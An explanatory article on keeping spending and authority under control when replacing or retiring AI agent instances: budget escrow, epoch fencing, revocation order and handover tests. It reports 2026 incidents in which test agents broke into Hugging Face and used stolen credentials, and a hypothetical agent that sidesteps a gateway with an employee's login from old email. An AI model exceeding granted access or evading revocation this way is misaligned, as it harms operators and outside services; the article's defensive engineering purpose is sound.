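### Dividing the budget beforehand

Zhu and Wang's design divides a budget into units, each with one owner at a time. A *credit* is a set of units that only its owner can spend. If the shop has a budget of ten refunds, it might give four to A's side and four to B's, and keep two. The idea comes from database research on *escrow*, in which each copy of a database gets a share of a limited quantity.

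Every unit is in one of six states, and the totals always add up to the original budget:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

A unit is in transit while it moves from one owner to another. The sender deducts the unit from its balance before sending the transfer, so neither side can spend it if the message gets lost. A single permanent record determines whether the recipient accepted the transfer or the sender cancelled it.

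A worker reserves a unit before making a payment and marks it as uncertain just before sending the request, much as the shop's gateway saves a request before forwarding it. If the worker crashes between marking the unit and sending the request, the unit is tied up even though no payment went out. Keeping the reserved and uncertain states separate makes recovery easier, because the system can release a reserved unit on its own if the worker's records prove that the request never left, but it needs evidence from the receiving end to release an uncertain one.

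The design also prevents double counting when agents share work. If A and B each tell a helper agent that €400 remains, but both mean the same €400, a helper that adds up the reports will count €800. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, an agent that reads results from two others doesn't acquire their budgets, and the system combines two credits only after checking that they have no units in common.

The main drawback is that one side may run out of refund money while the other has some left unused. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the budget according to expected demand, keeping small reserves in several places and rebalancing before a planned disconnection. These measures reduce the amount left unused but can't eliminate it.

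### How two payments become three

The case of the two-payment budget, in which a controller gives a silent worker's share to someone else, goes wrong as follows:

| Step | What happens | Units available | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller gives A and B one unit each | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B pays a refund | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A sends a refund request and gets no reply | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | The controller declares A dead and gives its unit to B | 1 | 1 |
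| 5 | B pays another refund | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | A's request goes through | 0 | 3 |

If each refund is €400, the refunds total €1,200, which exceeds the €800 budget. The mistake is in step 4, because a timeout doesn't prove that A's request failed. Idempotency keys don't prevent the overspending. B's second refund may be for a different customer, with its own key, so the payment company has no reason to treat it as a repeat.

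In the safe version, A marks its unit as uncertain before sending the request. The timeout in step 4 then leads only to an enquiry, and the unit stays where it is. B has already spent its own unit, so the gateway refuses its second refund. What happens next depends on what the controller can find out about A's request:

| Evidence about A's request | What happens to A's unit | Total payments |
|---|---|---|
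| A receipt proves that the payment went through | The controller marks it as spent | 2 |
| The gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and never will | It returns to the budget, and B can use it | At most 2 |
| Nobody can find out | It stays uncertain, or an administrator writes it off | At most 2 |

The gateway can issue the certificate in the second row only if it has a newer epoch in place and no record of accepting A's request. The newer epoch makes the gateway refuse the request if it arrives late, but it can't withdraw a request the gateway has already accepted.

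If an administrator writes the unit off and a receipt turns up later, the system records the receipt but doesn't release any of the budget. The shop may lose the use of €400 of its refund budget, and someone would have to approve a new budget to replace it.

### What the guarantee depends on

Zhu and Wang prove that the payments made, plus the most that uncertain payments could cost, never exceed the budget. Their result depends on nine assumptions, the most important of which for a detached copy is that an agent can reach the protected service only through the gateway. They say that checking epochs only where the budget is stored doesn't stop an old worker with direct credentials.

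The gateway must also detect repeated requests, reject requests from old epochs, report accurately on past requests, and be able to block charges above the reserved amount. The databases must not lose saved data, and nobody must tamper with them.

Within these limits, the cap on total spending holds even if a hostile agent asks for overlapping budgets, repeats old messages or presents an old epoch. The agent can still waste its own share, or start many payments and leave them unresolved so that nobody else can use the money. Zhu and Wang therefore recommend limiting how much any one worker can reserve.

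The guarantee is weaker when the receiving service cooperates less. If the service issues receipts but can't recognise a repeated request, the shop can still avoid reusing uncertain units, though it may never get them back. If the shop has only the agent's own report of what it spent, the budget records may add up but still misstate the amount spent.

Zhu and Wang first tested the design with model checking, in which a program explores every possible sequence of events in a small model. Their main model had two units and two workers, and the program found no violation in its 16,592 states. A second model, of how credits split and recombine, had only 21 states. When the researchers deliberately let a timeout release a unit, the program found the resulting error within a few steps.

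The researchers then built a prototype with separate databases for the budget and the gateway, and killed its processes at critical moments, such as just before or after saving a payment. The budget held in all ten test cases, which included nine forced crashes. The tests ran on one computer, without a language model or a real payment service. The prototype also can't transfer credits between databases or combine them, although both are central to the design. The researchers are affiliated with Accentrust, which develops governance technology for agents, and didn't release their code with the paper. The argument against timeout refunds doesn't depend on the prototype and is easy to check by hand, but it is much less certain that a large system could follow all the rules.

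### Caps that the service enforces

A spending cap enforced by the payment company applies to anyone who uses the company's key, even if the shop can't reach A and hasn't noticed that A is still running. A budget kept in the shop's gateway doesn't limit a copy that has that key.

Suppose the shop pays refunds from a separate account containing €2,000, and the payment company refuses any refund larger than the remaining balance. A can then pay out at most €2,000. This is an exclusive credit in Zhu and Wang's sense, with the company keeping the record.

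A fixed balance is safer than a daily cap, as long as A can't top it up. A cap of €2,000 a day would let A pay out €60,000 in thirty days. The company should also apply the limit to the whole account rather than to each key, because A could get around a per-key limit if it can create keys.

If A and B share the account, A can also use up the money B needs. Separate accounts avoid this, but the shop then has to add up the balances to find out how much all its instances could spend in total.

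Some services add up charges only afterward. Zhu and Wang point out that if a provider can charge more than the reserved amount and report it later, the customer can't guarantee a spending limit through its own calculations. Even an enforced cap covers only what the service counts, so taxes, currency conversion or later adjustments may add to the cost.

Other actions need their own limits, such as a maximum number of emails or customer records. Zhu and Wang's budgets keep these quantities separate, so an agent can't trade ten unused low-risk reads for one high-risk write unless someone has authorised the exchange. But a count gives little protection when a single action can do great harm. An agent limited to one deletion could still delete the order database, so the refund agent shouldn't have that permission at all.

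### Evidence on deliberate copying

A copy might also be out of reach because someone stole it or because an AI system copied itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) describes the institute's 201 tasks for measuring these skills. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), replicating onto other computers and staying there.

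AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, concludes that several of these skills are improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, from the news site Transformer, describes fast increases in self-replication capabilities, while the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* highlights that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the tests. Both can be true, because a model may be able to perform a task without ever attempting it unprompted. The results are also about a year old, which is a long time for measurements of this kind.

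In 2026, agents did act outside their test environments. The best-documented case is an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills. The models ran on OpenAI's own systems, so this wasn't a case of a model copying itself elsewhere. OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
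|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator access to an internal service, takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents gain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
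| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and begins containment |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the model family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which it had missed |

OpenAI took its first containment measures nine days after the intrusion began and about a day after the alert of 19 July. But *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison's summary of a talk by OpenAI, dates the first revocations to 19 July itself. The full shutdown took until 29 July, although OpenAI controlled the machines that ran the models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

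Three days after the agents' credentials were revoked on 5 July, agents were on the internet, where they found and used other people's credentials. OpenAI had not issued these credentials, so it needed other companies to revoke them.

Hugging Face couldn't stop the agents' processes, and neither can any other service that receives requests from a detached copy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, before either company had established whose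 agents were responsible.

Soon afterwards, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

These incidents show that agents can exceed the access their operator intended, and that the operator may take days to notice. They don't establish how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way, because OpenAI and AISI had both switched off some safeguards for the tests, and AISI had given its agents open internet access.

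### Why fencing can't contain such a copy

Fencing is enough for a slow worker whose code stops when a service refuses it.

Suppose instead that A, after the gateway refuses it under epoch 7, finds an employee's login for the payment company in an old email. A logs in and sends the refund. The request contains a valid credential but no epoch, so the company has nothing to compare. Revoking A's key or binding A's token to a private key doesn't help, because A is using the employee's login instead.

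A could also use a service the shop never thought to protect, such as a supplier's ordering website. Each new service needs its own check, and the shop can add one only where it knows A might use the service. Zhu and Wang's guarantee has the same limit because it doesn't cover direct credentials or any route around the gateway.

While the shop still controls A's machine, it can restrict A's outbound connections. Once it loses the machine, it depends on the services themselves to restrict A. A cap on the whole refund account still works if A logs in as the employee, as long as the employee can't raise the cap. The shop then knows that A can take no more than €2,000 from that account, but it doesn't know how much A could take from accounts it might find elsewhere.

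## In what order should authority be moved from one instance to another?

To move the refund job from A to B, the shop has to block A's access, find out what A did, and only then let B pay the refund. B can read the order and call its model in the meantime, because only its payment has to wait.

1. The scheduler stops renewing A's lease, and the authorization server stops issuing credentials to A. Otherwise A could replace each credential the shop revokes.
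2. The scheduler raises the epoch from 7 to 8 and gets confirmation from every gateway or service that checks epochs. They now refuse new requests from A.
3. The shop revokes A's credentials and any that A created or passed to helpers. This covers services that don't check epochs.
4. The shop accounts for requests that A sent before it lost access, because revocation doesn't recall them.
5. Ordinary code reads from the payment company which refunds went through.
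6. The shop settles each uncertain request. It can resend the request under the original idempotency key, get proof that it failed, or have a person decide.
7. The scheduler lets B pay.

Until step 7, the gateway should accept only reads and resends of saved requests from B, even though B already has epoch 8.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested the first two steps with a worker process that had already scheduled an action when a controller told it to stop. When the controller only sent a cancellation, the receiver still accepted the action in both runs. It also accepted the action when the controller had retired the worker's authority at the issuer but hadn't yet fenced the receiver. When the controller had done both, the receiver refused the action, even after a restart. The actions were harmless records on one computer, so the test checks the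 logic of the order but doesn't measure any real service.

#### Confirmation from every gateway

A confirmation that a revocation "succeeded" may mean only that a server received it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent revocations to eight gateways through two relay programs, each responsible for four gateways. One relay confirmed receipt and saved the message, but a deliberate network fault kept it from forwarding the message. Its gateways continued to accept the old authority, and in every round 112 of 225 test calls took effect. That share depends on how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often such faults occur.

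A live agent also ran on ten tasks, twice under each condition. When every gateway had the revocation, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. With the fault, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or database records 145 times. No protocol can deliver a revocation to an unreachable gateway, so the shop may have to revoke that gateway's own payment key.

#### Helpers with other work

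Revoking all the authority A passed on can stop legitimate work. For example, a helper agent may be checking addresses for both A's refund job and a separate delivery job. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets the helper continue a task only if another valid authorization covers exactly the same remaining work and the switch to it is atomic. The helper can then finish the delivery work without keeping any authority it got from A.

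#### Cleaning up later

B can start before the shop deletes A's files or frees its memory. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) fences the old writers, selects the state the replacement may inherit, starts the replacement, and then reclaims the old resources. This is safe if B can't reach anything that A may still be writing.

### When two steps change places

| Order followed | What can go wrong |
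|---|---|
| Revoke A's token before blocking new ones | A gets another token in between and continues |
| Read past refunds before raising the epoch | A pays after the reading, and B pays again |
| Let B pay before settling A's request | Both payments go through if their keys differ |
| Revoke A's credential before giving B read access | Nobody can check A's refunds if only A's credential could list them |

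Raising the epoch and revoking the credentials can happen at the same time, as long as both are complete before the shop reads the list.

Kovrr's *Decommissioning AI Agents*, a vendor guide, recommends a different order. The operator freezes new work, lets current work finish, redirects remaining traffic and only then revokes the credentials. According to Kovrr, revoking first leaves partial transactions and half-written records that nobody owns, while waiting for the queue to empty takes a few hours.

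This advice makes sense for a planned replacement, when A still responds and follows instructions. A can finish its €400 refund and report the result, so B never has to deal with an uncertain payment. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a similar handover, where new requests go to the replacement while the old instance completes its existing ones. But a silent or disobedient instance may not finish cleanly, so the shop has to fence it first. Even a planned handover needs a deadline, after which the shop switches to the seven-step procedure.

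### The earliest safe payment

How long B has to wait depends mostly on how the shop can shut A out. When A may have sent a request that the shop can't account for, the earliest safe moment to check the list and pay is

time until the payment company can accept nothing more from A + longest processing time + lag of the refund list.

In the examples below, the company finishes every accepted request within 60 seconds and lists the result within another 10 seconds. All times count from when the shop decides to replace A.

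#### All calls pass through a gateway

The shop's gateway checks epochs against the scheduler's database, and raising the epoch takes one second. If the gateway's saved list shows no outstanding refund, B can pay after about one second.

If A has an outstanding request, the gateway may have saved it just before the epoch changed but not yet forwarded it. If we allow five seconds for forwarding, B can check the company's list after 1 + 5 + 60 + 10 = 76 seconds. If the company supports idempotency keys, the gateway can instead resend the saved request immediately.

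#### Direct calls with five-minute tokens

Here A calls the company directly, and the company checks only a token's signature and expiry time. A may have received a token just before the shop stopped issuing them, and that token could work for another 300 seconds. If the company's clock could be five seconds slow, the total is 300 + 5 + 60 + 10 = 375 seconds, or 6 minutes and 15 seconds.

The shop doesn't need to add time for network delays on the way to the company, because a token that arrives after it expires no longer works. If the issuer's log shows that A got its last token four minutes before the decision, that token has only 60 seconds left and the total falls to 135 seconds.

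B has to wait even if A never sent anything, because the shop has no complete record of A's calls. With the fixed key "refund-R-81", B could pay sooner, but A could still issue a store credit while its token works.

#### A static key shared with other programs

In the third shop, A and four other programs share a key that never expires. Before disabling that key, the shop has to create a new one that A can't read and move B and the other four programs to it. If this takes two hours and it takes up to 60 seconds for all the company's servers to stop accepting the old key, B can pay after 7,200 + 60 + 60 + 10 = 7,330 seconds, a little over two hours.

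If B already has a new key, the shop could disable the old key immediately and let B pay after 130 seconds. The other four programs would then stop working until someone updated them. If the shop doesn't know which programs use the key, it can't say how long an orderly change would take.

| Deployment | Earliest safe payment | Delays the shop can know | Delays it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, nothing outstanding | About 1 second | Time to change the epoch | None, if every call uses the gateway |
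| Gateway, one request outstanding | 76 seconds, or at once with a key | Time to change the epoch | Forwarding, processing and list lag |
| Direct calls, five-minute tokens | 375 seconds | Token lifetime and time of issue | Clock error, processing and list lag |
| Shared static key | 7,330 seconds | When each listed program has changed keys | Spread of the revocation, processing and list lag |

### When nobody knows the longest delay

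The 60-second processing limit matters in all but the first row, and many companies promise no such limit. If A's request can take 15 minutes, B may check the list after 375 seconds, find no refund and pay the customer again.

Zhu and Wang's revocation protocol returns one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause actions, it still can, or it cannot be determined which. An expiry time counts as evidence that the old authority has ended only if the service reliably enforces it, and the agent's own claim to have stopped doesn't count.

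When nobody can tell whether A's request has gone through or still could, the shop can wait longer, ask a person or risk a duplicate. Waiting doesn't remove the risk of a duplicate, so it suits work that can be late and is easy to correct if duplicated, such as updating an internal report. The shop can risk sending a second shipping notice but not a second refund, so for the €400 refund a person should ask the payment company to confirm or cancel A's request.

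That person needs to know what A sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the saved request together with the authorization the agent used to submit it until the outcome is known.

### Tests an operator can run

The shop can test a handover with small refunds on a test account. It should count the refunds in the company's records, because the agents' reports are unreliable.

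| Test | How to run it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a worker | Freeze A, let its lease expire, appoint B, then resume A both before and after B pays | The gateway refuses A both times and logs the refusals |
| Delay a request | Hold A's forwarded refund in a proxy, complete the handover, then release it | The customer gets one refund, or the job remains marked as uncertain |
| Restore a snapshot | Restart B from a snapshot taken before it paid | The gateway refuses the restored copy until the scheduler gives it a new epoch |
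| Try a retired credential | Use A's old key, access token and refresh token at every service and gateway | Every attempt fails, and no test record changes |

The restored copy should fail the snapshot test even if all its files match B's. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) never treats two generations of an agent as the same holder of authority just because their content is identical.

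The credential test should include a harmless write as well as a read, since a service may enforce different rules for each. The shop should then check whether either attempt changed anything. Liu and colleagues compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete on eight prepared cases, only one of which was actually complete. A rule that relied on the relay's saved message wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that required confirmation from every gateway wrongly passed five. The third rule, which also checked the calls and their effects over a fixed period, was right in all eight cases. The cases came from the researchers' own test suite, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are.

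#### Testing the scheduler

A handover can also fail because the scheduler has wrong information about its workers. Jarmak recommends testing the scheduler under these conditions:

- Its record of who is working on a job is out of date.
- It receives a half-finished result.
- It misses a change of state altogether.
- A reports completion after the scheduler has given the job to B.
- The scheduler restarts while work is in progress.

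The tester runs the same work with and without the fault and compares every state change, because a run can go wrong midway and still end correctly. The method comes from Sieve, a tool that found bugs in mature Kubernetes controllers whose logic was correct as long as their information was accurate. In the fourth test, the shop's job database should reject A's report by checking both the epoch and the attempt number.

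#### Killing a worker at the right moment

Jarmak also recommends killing a worker at five points around each external action:

1. before it sends the request
2. after it sends the request but before the service acts
3. after the service acts but before the worker learns of it
4. after the worker learns of it but before it saves the result
5. after it saves the result

If a test kills the worker after a fixed delay, such as two seconds, it may miss the intended point, so the test has to confirm where the worker stopped. The test program also mustn't give the replacement any information about what happened, because the real system wouldn't have it.

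Running the test on a deliberately faulty version of the system helps check the test itself. If B starts again without looking up past refunds or reusing the key, killing A at the third point should cause a double payment. If it doesn't, the test may be missing the gap or suppressing the real payment.

Jarmak publishes these tests as a protocol and reports few results. In one trial, a killed worker's replacement passed all 13 checks, but the trial covered only one kill under one configuration. The shop should repeat the tests after changing its scheduler, timeouts or retry settings. It should also kill workers several times within one run, since leftover leases and queues can make later recoveries worse.

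### Retiring an agent for good

When operators retire an agent without replacing it, nobody may notice that its access still works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the end of a task, a cancelled workflow and a change of model among the events that should trigger revocation.

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell products for this problem. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, commissioned a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released in April 2026. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive discusses the company's findings that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had live credentials, and that 51% of agentic chatbots' external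 actions relied on hard-coded credentials. Neither source shows how often anyone misused this access.

The theft of access tokens from Drift, a chat tool for sales teams, shows how access left active can cause harm. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security*, which the identity vendor Okta also published on its blog, the theft exposed more than 700 organisations. Many of the tokens were months old but still active, so connected services such as Salesforce treated the thieves' requests as normal.

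Practitioners in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommend reviewing an agent's last 60 days of activity to find out who and what depends on it. They advise revoking its keys on the provider's platform and removing settings that let one cloud accept another's tokens. They suggest deactivating the agent before deleting it, so the operator can restore it if something breaks.

Revoking a session doesn't remove the agent's identity. South warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which someone could later use. Retiring an agent permanently therefore includes deleting its identity and removing it from every access list.

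An agent may also leave work behind. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece from the compliance vendor Sprinto, recommends finding scheduled jobs and tasks passed to other agents, then sorting them by whether anyone can undo them. Some dependencies never appear in a queue. In the article's example, a renewal system prepares a quote from a customer record that is out of date because the agent that maintained it has been retired.

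The piece also proposes recording when the operator disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came later, some access still works. For the refund agent, the shop would need to get the time of the last action from the payment company and every other service A could reach, because the gateway's log doesn't include A's direct calls.
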